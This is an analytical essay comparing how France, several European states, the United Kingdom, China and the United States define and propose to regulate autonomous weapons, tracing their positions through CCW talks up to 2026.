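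Critics can fairly object that France renounced only a weapon that no army would want. The ethics committee opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because they would break the chain of command and could cause an identity crisis among soldiers, and few generals would welcome either. In Germany, Dahlmann and Dickow found that soldiers tended to dislike the idea of losing control to a machine.

The committee attributed everything that armies want from autonomy to the permitted class, partially autonomous weapons. These could react to missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound, fight off swarms of drones, get through heavily defended airspace and patrol an area for longer than any crew could. AI for Humanity, in a report on French AI policy, had warned France about this kind of result. It cautioned against a definition so exclusive that it "would not cover any of the relevant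 systems", and also against one so inclusive that it threatened existing capabilities.

The committee thought that people could build the renounced weapons in the medium term, that terrorist groups and some states might seek them whatever the risk to their own troops, and that France should research ways of defending itself. Its remark about overriding specifications also shows why a conventional army might want them. Suppose a munition reaches its search area and finds no radars, but detects an enemy command post. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, a commander might prefer a weapon that could switch to the new target on its own. France's position rules this out unless a human approves the change, so France is giving up a capability that its commanders might want.

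However, a ban on changing the mission is easy to get round unless there is also a limit on how broad the mission can be. The commander could have written a broader mission, such as attacking any military equipment in the area, and the munition would then have hit the command post without changing it. The weapon would do the same thing in both cases, but it would be fully autonomous only if it changed its mission, and partially autonomous otherwise.

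France's reply to the critics is that it does not ignore the weapons it permits, since it wants states to regulate them, including by limiting their missions. In 2021 this was only partly convincing, because France asked states to adopt "national policies and measures", so each government would have decided for itself what counted as a precise mission or enough human control.

### The two-tier approach

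The 2022 paper from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden turned France's distinction into a general scheme, the two-tier approach. States would outlaw weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. The seven governments were firmer about regulation than France had been, proposing that states commit to develop or use the permitted weapons only if they met conditions on legal review, human control, accountability and safety.

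The seven governments reasoned that any weapon incapable of complying with humanitarian law is already "de facto prohibited", and that weapons completely outside human control are therefore unlawful. On that view, a state that accepted the ban would be acknowledging an existing obligation. This might have made the ban easier to accept, but it also gave governments that opposed new law an argument that it was unnecessary.

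France went further in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »*. It now supported a new protocol to the CCW and attached a plan drawn up with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. The plan covers weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets "without further human intervention". This definition is close to the American one and would include Harpy, which France's 2019 definition left out.

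The seven governments would ban weapons completely outside human control, which they still described as weapons that set their own objectives or modify their mission without human validation. They would also ban autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, that cause superfluous injury, or whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Most of this repeats existing law. But the clause on effects could cover a weapon with a very broad mission even if it never changes its own rules, which partly closes the gap in the French line. For the weapons they would permit, the governments wanted states to control or limit the types of target and the operation's duration, area and scale.

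France also wanted humans to remain able to monitor a weapon's reliability during its deployment, which would be difficult for a munition with no radio link. But it wanted this only "to the extent required by international humanitarian law", and states disagree about how much human control that law requires.

Germany (2024) took the same approach that November, calling for a prohibition of fully autonomous weapons and regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. In September 2025, the GGE debated whether to count "identify" among the functions that make a weapon autonomous. According to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), France compared trying to define the word with the group's failed attempt to define "lethality", and said that the characterisation "should remain wide reaching". At the end of the session, France and Germany joined 40 other states in declaring that they were ready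 to move towards negotiations on the basis of the GGE's draft.

France's acceptance of a broad definition is a partial reversal, since it had argued for years that these weapons did not exist. While the debate was about banning autonomous weapons as such, a broad definition threatened weapons that France might want. Under the two-tier approach, France can accept a broad definition because most of the weapons it covers would be regulated rather than banned. This is still a concession, since France would have to accept international rules for weapons it once wanted to leave out of the discussion.

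The seven governments' 2024 plan would still exclude "automated systems", and its clause on scope does not explain how those differ from autonomous ones. A government could therefore argue that Phalanx, or a munition that follows fixed rules, is automated and belongs in neither tier.

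## The British definition of a machine that understands intent

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence meant to stimulate debate, distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones and classed every drone then in service or development as automated. It described an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following rules set in advance, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. It described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system uses this understanding, and what it perceives around it, to bring about a desired state, and can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight and control.

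The ministry repeated the definition in its formal doctrine on drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). It warned staff to take care with the words "autonomous" and "automated", because manufacturers often call a product autonomous when the British armed forces would call it automated. The wording mattered because the ministry tied its policy on autonomous weapons, and its interpretation of international law, to these definitions.

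### What a weapon can lack and still attack by itself

To meet the definition, a machine must understand intent, act to bring about a desired state, choose between courses of action, and not depend on human oversight. A weapon that meets only the last condition can still select and attack targets by itself.

Under the British definition, the munition that hunts radars with no link to its crew is automated rather than autonomous. It does not depend on oversight after launch, but it does not understand why the commander wants the radars destroyed. If the purpose was to let aircraft cross the area safely, it would attack a radar even if the aircraft had already turned back. For the same reason, it is not really working towards a desired state. It perhaps chooses between alternatives when it picks one of two radars, but it cannot decide to jam them instead.

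The British definition does not depend on whether humans supervise the system. The ministry allowed that human oversight and control "may still be present" in an autonomous system, whereas France and Germany made the absence of both a condition. A very sophisticated drone could therefore be autonomous in the British sense even under constant supervision, while a simple drone would not be, even if nobody could recall it.

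In 2011 the ministry also wrote that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need to understand a situation as well as a human does. It classed a system that followed rules without that understanding as only automated, however complex the rules. Within weeks, the campaign group Drone Wars UK (2011) pointed out that many scientists and companies used "autonomous" very differently.

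The two definitions left a gap. A drone that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures does not follow written rules, and its makers cannot always predict its output, so it is hard to call it automated in the ministry's sense. It is not autonomous either, because recognising a tank does not require understanding a commander's intent. The ministry was also not always consistent in using its terms. In the 2011 paper, it said that the technology for autonomy did not exist yet, but later wrote that "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings.

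### A promise that cost little

In the 2017 doctrine, the ministry said that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" and had no intention of developing them. It added that no such weapons existed and that they were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". It also doubted that commanders or politicians would want them.

Britain already had the Phalanx naval gun, and the 2011 paper also mentions a land-based version that was shooting down rockets and mortar rounds in Afghanistan. The ministry argued that automatic fire was easier to justify in law when a human could not react in time, and that these weapons only destroyed incoming fire within very limited parameters. It classed them as automated, so they did not break the promise about fully autonomous weapons. In the ministry's view, they also complied with its policy that British weapons would "always be under human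 control", because a person set the parameters.

The 2017 promise left more room for future weapons than the ministry's 2011 position did. In 2011 the ministry described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who can authorise an attack. It wrote that letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed what humanitarian law requires, though it thought this assessment would be very difficult in cluttered surroundings. The ministry also said it had no intention, at that time, of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command and control over the weapon. That undertaking comes much closer to covering the drone than the 2017 promise does, because a drone can fire on its own sensors without understanding anyone's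 intent.

In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the campaign group Article 36 complained that a "narrow and futuristic" definition undermined a commitment it would otherwise have welcomed. It feared that Britain would be free to develop weapons in which computers repeatedly choose the targets. That fairly describes the promise, but the ministry put other limits on automated weapons. They needed a legal review, and for long missions in complex settings the ministry expected whoever was legally responsible to supervise throughout. It inferred that an armed system would need a two-way data link, though not necessarily a continuous one, so a munition with no link would have had trouble meeting the requirement.

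### The Lords ask for a different definition

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments, including the United States, France and Norway. The trade publication Airforce Technology reported that the committee warned of a "semantic haze" and recommended that Britain realign its definition. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a ban, told the publication that most states at the UN used some form of definition based on what a weapon does without human intervention after launch. Matt Hancock, then the minister for digital affairs, agreed in evidence that no internationally accepted definition existed. The committee may have exaggerated Britain's isolation, since German diplomats in Geneva were asking that same month for a definition that included self-awareness.

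The committee thought the definition limited Britain's ability to take part in international talks. It also feared an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", a phrase that Article 36's *Lords AI committee* highlights. This second concern was more practical, because if a weapon needs special treatment only when it understands intent, an armed force can automate detection, then selection, then firing, without anyone ever having to decide whether to go on. The government replied that summer that it had no plans to change the definition.

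### From one definition to none

The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine. The government's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* now refers readers to a newer publication on air power.

In June 2022 the ministry published a defence AI strategy and a policy statement called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The strategy includes a five-level scale of autonomy, which UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) reproduces. The lowest level covers systems that a human operates. A higher level, "task autonomy", covers systems that carry out preset tasks once an operator starts them, which the ministry would have called automated in 2011. "Highly autonomous" systems, at the top, make independent decisions within goals humans have defined. The scale is more realistic than the old division into two classes, but it does not establish which weapons count as autonomous weapons.

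The government uses a NATO definition for the general term "autonomous". Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, complained in a debate (Hansard, 2024) that the definition leaves "desired", "goals", "unpredictable" and "parameters" undefined.

Ministers nevertheless kept making the same promise. James Cartlidge, minister for defence procurement in 2023, said that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and had no intention of developing them, according to Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems*. The official definition available in 2017 showed that the promise excluded very little. Without an official definition, it is hard to know which weapons Cartlidge was ruling out.

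### The 2023 committee

Another Lords committee spent 2023 studying AI in weapon systems and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. Several witnesses wanted a clearer definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the committee that the lack of one was creating damaging ambiguity between governments. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of technology, warned that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, recommended the American definition.

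Noam Lubell, a professor of international law, disagreed, arguing in the UK Parliament transcript for principles that apply to whatever systems the armed forces use, however anyone defines them. Part of the reason was that the problem may begin before a weapon is involved, when software identifies an object as a possible target. A definition of autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends targets to a human crew, even if the crew nearly always accepts them.

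The committee sided with those who wanted a definition and proposed two. A "fully" autonomous weapon would, once activated, be able to identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention from an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement. France uses the same two terms but defines them differently. Under the French definitions, a munition that finds and attacks radars within limits set by its commander is only partially autonomous, but it would probably have been fully autonomous under the Lords committee's.

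If the government had adopted the committee's wording and kept its promise to have no fully autonomous weapons, the promise would have applied to some existing weapons, arguably including Phalanx in its automatic mode. That would have caused trouble for ministers, and hardly anybody wanted it. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative member of the committee, recalled in the 2024 debate that when the committee asked campaigners from Stop Killer Robots about Phalanx, they said their concerns did not apply to it. Hamilton said he would be surprised if the navy was not using Phalanx as an autonomous weapon against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

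### Why the government refused

The ministry had told the committee that an overly narrow definition "could become quickly outdated" and might hinder international discussions. Its own definition did become outdated, because it described how intelligent the machine was. In 2011 the ministry reported that most estimates put artificial intelligence five to fifteen years away, and planning software has since made it unclear which machines understand intent. The American definition instead describes what the weapon does after activation, which is easier to check and does not depend on the technology inside. The committee wanted a definition of that kind, so the risk of becoming outdated was a weaker objection to its proposal.

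In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), published that February, the ministry declined to adopt "an official or operative definition" for the time being and gave stronger reasons. It saw a strong tendency in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. With Russia at war in Ukraine, it considered this a threat to British defence. It expected adversaries to use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research elsewhere while developing unsafe weapons themselves. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, making much the same argument when he answered the Lords debate in April.

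The ministry also objected that the proposed definitions were based only on what a weapon could do at one point in its life, and ignored the controls on it. Suppose a missile can choose its own target, but the armed forces have locked that function and an operator orders every strike. A ban based on what the missile could do would still cover it.

This is a good argument against banning everything that a broad definition covers. But the committee had not proposed such a ban, as the ministry acknowledged, and the two-tier approach does not require one. The United States has an official definition and still opposes a binding treaty, so adopting a definition does not commit a government to a ban. The ministry's fear was more reasonable in Britain's case because many governments have promised to renounce "fully autonomous" weapons, and Britain would have been putting that label on weapons it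 intended to keep.

Finally, the ministry argued that existing law already prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee. But a government needs to know which weapons raise the question of human control before it can explain how the law applies to them. Browne compared making policy without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

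Since 2022 the government has instead required weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement". It presents this as how it ensures meaningful human control. The ministry explained both parts of the phrase in its reply to the Lords.

The context includes the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risks of its behaviour. A high-speed air defence system, or a weapon in a battle at sea, might justify more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. Humans are involved whenever authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit the system or its effects. Before use, this includes testing, training and legal review. During use, people set the weapon's parameters and monitor its performance. Afterwards, they investigate what happened and update the system.

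This improves on the 2011 approach because the requirement applies whether or not a weapon understands anything. Phalanx needs human involvement, and so does a munition that follows fixed rules. The difficulty is that so many activities count as involvement. A commander who limits a munition to a small area for ten minutes is involved in its use, but so is an engineer who tested its software two years earlier. The ministry set no minimum, such as requiring a person to approve the target or be able to abort the attack. The committee had recognised that a minimum would be hard to set because it depends on the weapon's complexity, the operator's training, and where and for how long the weapon operates. It still wanted the government to ensure human control at every stage, particularly when a weapon selects and attacks targets.

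The ministry accepted the general commitment and agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, gave its reply "two cheers" and kept asking for a definition.

### More autonomy, still without a definition

In 2017 the ministry said Britain needed "increasing automation, not autonomy". The armed forces have since abandoned that language. The RAF states "a clear intent to further develop autonomy" in a strategy for drones that work alongside crewed aircraft, and describes the technology as ready now. When a Labour MP asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, began his answer with the government's plan for networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

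The change is partly one of vocabulary, because some of what the RAF now calls autonomy would have been called automation in 2011. But it makes the old promise harder to interpret, since Britain openly intends to have autonomous systems and only the word "fully" distinguishes them from the weapons it has renounced. Although Britain has no national definition, it did not block the elements that the GGE agreed in September 2026.

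## China's five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon

In a working paper for the GGE's April 2018 session, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The list combines conditions that France and Germany also used, such as the absence of human control and the ability to learn, with some of China's own. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) quotes it in full alongside eleven other official definitions. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), for the July 2022 session, gives almost the same list.

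| Characteristic | What it means | A change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries a large enough charge, or other means, to kill | A payload that only disables people |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task | An operator who approves each target |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon has started, there is no way to stop it | An off switch |
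| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Software that limits it to one type of target |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | Software that its makers fix before launch |

In 2018, China used the five characteristics to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. In 2022, it used nearly the same wording to describe only the weapons it called "unacceptable" and wanted states to prohibit.

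### One missing characteristic is enough

A ban on weapons with all five characteristics covers one of the 32 possible combinations of having or lacking each. A ban on weapons with any of the five would be absurd, because it would include ordinary artillery shells, which are lethal and cannot be recalled. Requiring several conditions at once is therefore reasonable, and the American definition does it too. The Chinese list is flawed because an army can easily remove some of the characteristics from a weapon and leave it about as dangerous as before.

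Suppose a drone searches a city and kills anyone it finds. It learns as it flies, and nobody can control it or call it back. This drone has all five characteristics. If its makers add a radio command that ends the flight, it no longer has the third characteristic and the ban does not apply. Under China's wording, a weapon has that characteristic only if there is no way to stop it, so the command counts even if nobody is watching the drone or has time to react. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a failsafe for shutting down a malfunctioning weapon would be enough to avoid the ban.

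The makers could instead leave out the off switch and freeze the software before launch. The drone would still kill anyone it found, and nobody could stop it, but it would not learn from its surroundings during the flight. The makers could also collect data from each flight and install better software before the next one. The drones would then improve from week to week, but none would "evolve" during a mission, so they would not meet the evolution condition, at least if it applies to the machine and not to the whole programme.

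The fourth condition requires that the weapon kill regardless of its target. Such a weapon already violates the rule of distinction, so China was proposing to ban weapons that no army may lawfully use. The condition also fits oddly with the fifth, because the weapon must be sophisticated enough to learn things its makers did not expect, yet not distinguish between a soldier and a child. The radar-hunting munition meets neither condition, because it attacks only signals that match a profile and it does not learn.

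### Whether all five must be present

China's wording is slightly ambiguous. In both papers, the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" the five. That phrase usually widens a category, but if a weapon must have every characteristic to qualify, adding more would narrow it. China did not explain which it meant.

In the next paragraph of the 2022 paper, China proposes a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", which strongly suggests that a weapon must have all five to be banned. China confirmed this at the July session, after Canada objected that the emphasis on lethality could leave room for non-lethal autonomous weapons. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that China saw no problem with including lethality, because the five features had to be taken together and none could be singled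 out.

This settles how to read the list but does not answer Canada's point. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, one that only blinds or stuns people falls outside the ban even if it has the other four.

Kania treated the 2018 version of the list as a set of requirements, and Gerald Mako's article *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) also calls the five traits cumulative, meaning that a weapon must have all of them to count as unacceptable. Mako thinks this high threshold leaves out many weapons that China itself is developing, including some that could fail in practice to tell civilians from combatants.

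### What China asks of "acceptable" weapons

China's argument for a narrow ban starts from the "killing chain", the steps of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that lead to an attack. In China's view, a weapon that is autonomous at only some of these steps need not be indiscriminate, and China feared that a general ban would damage legitimate defence and the peaceful use of the technology. Its example was a reconnaissance drone, which can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns because its autonomy plays no part in killing. That is true of a drone that only takes pictures, but less true of one whose software also picks out targets for other weapons.

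Under the 2022 proposal, states would regulate the weapons they did not ban. An "acceptable" weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, allow humans to suspend it at any time, and comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China also wanted human interaction with the weapon throughout its life cycle, comprehensive training for its developers and users, and self-restraint in research and development.

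China's requirement to be able to suspend the weapon at any time is stricter than anything France and Germany had proposed. Their 2021 outline exempted weapons for which an off switch was not technically feasible. Taken literally, this requirement rules out any munition that flies without a radio link.

Such a munition fits neither of China's two classes. It attacks only radars and does not learn, so it does not count as unacceptable, but it isn't acceptable either because nobody can suspend it. China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fall between the classes. The Lieber Institute article assumes that a weapon without all five characteristics is permitted as long as humans are appropriately involved. On a stricter reading, an army would have to add a link that lets someone suspend the munition, or give the munition up. The choice between these readings may not matter much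 in practice, since China also wrote that countries should decide on their own measures according to their "national situation". A government could therefore set itself an easy standard and still claim to be following the scheme.

### A ban on use but not on development

China's April 2018 paper contained no call for a ban. Days later, on the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham reported that when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked what this meant, the delegation said it supported a ban on use, but not on development or production.

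The campaign added China to its list of governments calling for a ban, which had grown to 26, but marked it with an asterisk. The addition was still a success for the campaign, because the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council had all rejected new law that week. The Chinese delegation had not promised that China would refrain from building fully autonomous weapons, and on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania concluded that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

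A ban on use alone is a weak restraint because states could build, stockpile and train with the weapons, and would then have to keep their promise during a war, when they would be most tempted to break it. This kind of ban has a precedent in the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China cited as a model in 2016 and again in 2022. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer the weapons, but not to develop or make them. A use-only ban also suited China's wish, stated in the April paper, that the talks should not impede the development of AI.

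The bigger weakness came from combining the use-only ban with the five characteristics. If China meant the same weapons in its announcement as in its paper, it was offering not to use a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop, while keeping the right to build one. By August 2020, 30 states had reportedly endorsed a ban, and Taddeo and Blanchard cite China as an example of why it was hard to know which weapons those states had in mind.

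In 2022 China wrote about prohibiting unacceptable weapons and did not limit the prohibition to their use. It did not say whether its position on development had changed.

### Strategic ambiguity or a sincere minimum

Kania, then a specialist on the Chinese armed forces at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, suspected that China was being strategically ambiguous. On this reading, China publicly sides with the campaigners but defines the weapons so narrowly that it can develop almost anything. A ban on weapons with the five characteristics might even legitimise weapons without them. China might also hope to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose voters care more about the issue. Kania connects this with the Chinese military's idea of "legal warfare", in which a country uses the law to restrict its adversary while trying to avoid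 restrictions itself.

The air force's contest supports this reading, as does the timing of the announcement, which came days after a paper that had not mentioned a ban. Kania also cites a 2011 Chinese military dictionary that defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. That would include many weapons that lack the five characteristics. Taddeo and Blanchard present this as an earlier and different Chinese definition of lethal autonomous weapons. But by Kania's account the dictionary defines another term, and a military dictionary would naturally cover more than a proposed ban. The entry shows that the Chinese military had a name for such weapons, but not that China's diplomats were hiding a broader definition.

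The other reading is that China sincerely wants to prohibit the worst weapons before anyone has them. Its interest in a definition predates 2018. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, from December 2016, it wrote that states had to settle the definition and scope before discussing anything else, and it supported a binding protocol. At the GGE's first meeting in 2017, it urged states not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten", which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4* took as a sign that governments wanted to act early.

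Chinese delegates have also defended the definition in interviews. An internet forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes researchers who found that the delegates did not consider the definition narrow and thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in the United States. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and because diplomats would defend their government's definition whatever its motives. Their answer also covers only one of the five characteristics. A weapon with no human oversight may well exist soon, but that does not make it likely that the same weapon will be indiscriminate, unstoppable and able to learn beyond human expectations.

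The best evidence that China is sincere comes from Kania, who thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. Its command culture is so centralised that it hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom, and the Communist Party expects the armed forces to protect its rule. A weapon that changes in ways its makers did not expect threatens such a government. Kania recalls that a Chinese chatbot went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

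The two readings are compatible. Chinese leaders may really fear a machine that escapes control and also be pleased that banning it would require them to give up nothing. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, similarly find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between people and these weapons. The definition excludes the same weapons whatever the motive, so we can judge it without settling that question. A better test is how China responds when other governments propose something broader.

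### China's position in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 China told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Before negotiations, it wanted consensus on how to characterise the weapons and which of them to regulate, according to the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). It also called on countries to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, which went further than its 2018 position. But the CCW decides by consensus, so China could help determine when conditions were mature.

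The following week, 156 states in the committee voted for a resolution urging the GGE to complete its work. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In its paper for the CCW's November 2025 meeting, China praised the convention as the right forum and asked for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns, but it did not include the five characteristics or call for a ban. The omission may not mean much, since the Lieber Institute article describes China's threshold for a ban as unchanged in the GGE through 2025.

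When the GGE's last session opened on 31 August 2026, the draft described autonomous weapons much more broadly than China had in 2018. It covered any weapon that could identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating it. China accepted the general structure and asked for two changes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

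China wanted to delete a sentence under which a weapon still counted as autonomous if a human had designed or programmed a set of potential targets for it. China found the sentence vague and feared it could cover ordinary missiles. Pakistan had just called the same sentence "the heart of the paragraph". Without that sentence, a government could more easily argue that a munition sent to attack any tank in a wide area is not autonomous, because a person chose tanks as the target.

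China also wanted to add that the weapons are "designed to be used to kill people" and capable of doing so. This wording is narrower than China's 2022 definition of lethality, which required only a sufficient payload. The radar-hunting munition has the payload, but it is meant to destroy equipment. Switzerland objected to the words "designed to" because they would shift attention from what a weapon can do to what its makers say it is for. The Dutch chair also had doubts about them, and warned that removing sentences from the paragraph would badly damage the text.

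Both requests would have narrowed the text, which fits the suspicion that China wants to protect weapons it is developing. But China did not ask the group to add indiscriminate effect, learning or the lack of an off switch to the description. Like France, it could accept a broader description once that description no longer determined which weapons states would ban.

China then joined the consensus on 4 September. The following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it welcomed the result and hoped that the conference in November would agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. It did not specify what kind of mandate it wanted, though Austria, speaking just before, had asked for one to negotiate a protocol.

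## The United States declaration of 2023 and the summit texts on military AI

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. France, Germany, Britain and China all began by defining a weapon, but the US declaration does not. It covers every military use of AI, so its provisions apply whether or not a weapon is "fully autonomous".

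### A declaration about AI rather than weapons

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, whose official two-page November text is hosted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, defines AI as a machine's ability to do things that would "otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising patterns or generating recommendations. It describes autonomy as "a spectrum" that involves "a system operating without further human intervention after activation". These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a spectrum has degrees, whereas a system either needs further intervention or does not. The February version appears to have included only the second, judging by the summary in Inside Unmanned Systems. The definition also doesn't mention targets, so a payroll program that runs overnight would count as autonomous. This does little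 harm, since the same rules apply to all "military AI capabilities", autonomous or not.

Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks, two Pentagon officials of whom only Steene had worked on the declaration, wrote in a commentary for the Lieber Institute that "military AI capabilities" is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons. The phrase covers weapons, but also intelligence analysis, software that helps commanders decide, and systems for accounting, recruitment and promotion.

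The declaration's breadth is an advantage because it covers systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss. One example is a program that scans sensor data and gives a human crew a list of probable radars to attack. The treaty would miss it because a person orders each strike. A government also cannot avoid the declaration by adding an off switch to a drone, or by insisting that the drone does not understand anyone's intent. Picking an incoming missile out of a radar picture would arguably "otherwise require human intelligence", even if the weapon follows fixed rules, though a government might argue that such a weapon uses no AI. A mine that explodes when a certain weight presses on it probably stays outside the declaration, since that takes no intelligence.

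One set of rules has to suit both a missile and a payroll program, so the drafters chose flexible wording. Six of the ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be more rigorous when a failure would be more serious, which is sensible, but each government judges that for itself. The measure on bias covers only "unintended" bias, an exception that a rule written for weapons would hardly have needed. Steene and Jenks explain that an armed force might deliberately build a preference for language skills into its promotion software.

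None of the measures limits the types of target a weapon may attack, the area it may search or the length of its mission. A commander could send the radar-hunting munition over a whole province for a day, provided the armed forces had reviewed it, tested it for that use and trained the crew.

### The ten measures, and what changed in nine months

The February version had twelve statements of "best practices". The November version has ten measures, lettered A to J.

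| Measure | What states should do (November) | Difference from February |
|---|---|---|
| A | Make sure their armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" | States were to adopt and publish principles, without a reference to "these" |
| B | Take "appropriate steps", such as legal reviews, so that use is consistent with international law; consider using AI to protect civilians | "Effective steps" so that AI would "only" be used lawfully; nothing on using AI to protect civilians |
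| C | Have senior officials "effectively and appropriately" oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence AI, including weapons | "All" high-consequence AI; neither adverb |
| D | Take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" |
| E | Make sure relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care" | The same, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| F | Use methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can understand and audit | "Auditable", without specifying by whom |
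| G | Train users and those who approve use to understand the system, make informed judgments and avoid automation bias | Nothing on automation bias |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them | No real difference |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives; check that those which keep learning remain safe, for example by monitoring | Monitoring was a requirement rather than an example |
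| J | Adopt "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to switch a system off | States were to build that ability in |
| None | Nothing on nuclear weapons | Keep human control over decisions to use them |
| None | Nothing on exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI |

The declaration's introduction became slightly stronger on law between February and November. In the February wording, reproduced by the legal research blog beSpacific (2023), the use of AI "in armed conflict" had to comply with humanitarian law. By November, all military use of AI had to comply with applicable international law. Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration adds no legal obligations, so the new wording only reminds states of the ones they already have.

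The measures mostly became softer between the February and November texts. Measure J matters most for a munition with no radio link. Under the February text, states should design such a munition so that it or a person could end a flight that went wrong. Under the November text, they can rely on other safeguards instead, perhaps a small search area. The November wording is easier to apply to every kind of AI, but it drops a requirement that would have been demanding for some weapons.

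Measure F became clearer and narrower. Steene and Jenks note that it does not require that anyone outside a country's defence establishment be able to audit anything. Measure C also has a gap in both versions, because it requires senior officials to oversee a weapon's development and deployment but not its use. According to Steene and Jenks, the measures on law, care and training deal with use.

The declaration's best addition is the warning in measure G about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. A crew that approves every radar on a list without looking has made the decision only formally. Training is one of the few proposed remedies.

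Besides the measures, the November text lists six things that endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures, publicise their commitment, release "appropriate information" about implementation, support similar efforts, keep talking to each other and promote the measures elsewhere. The promise to release information is useful because outsiders otherwise cannot check whether states are implementing the measures, but each government decides what is appropriate to release.

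### Human judgment and nuclear weapons

The November text does not contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the American standard for human involvement in the use of force, which comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. It retains "appropriate care", which Steene and Jenks connect with following the law of armed conflict and considering risks from the start of a project. It also says that trained personnel should make "context-informed judgments" about using a system, as the February version did. A commander can make such a judgment before launch and leave the choice of target to the weapon.

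The February version also asked states to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the closest the declaration came to a prohibition, since a state that followed it could not have let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The drafters removed the whole statement, which contained the only mention of "human control". The nearest remaining wording is "a responsible human chain of command and control", which is almost the same as the phrase in the GGE's guiding principles and no more demanding.

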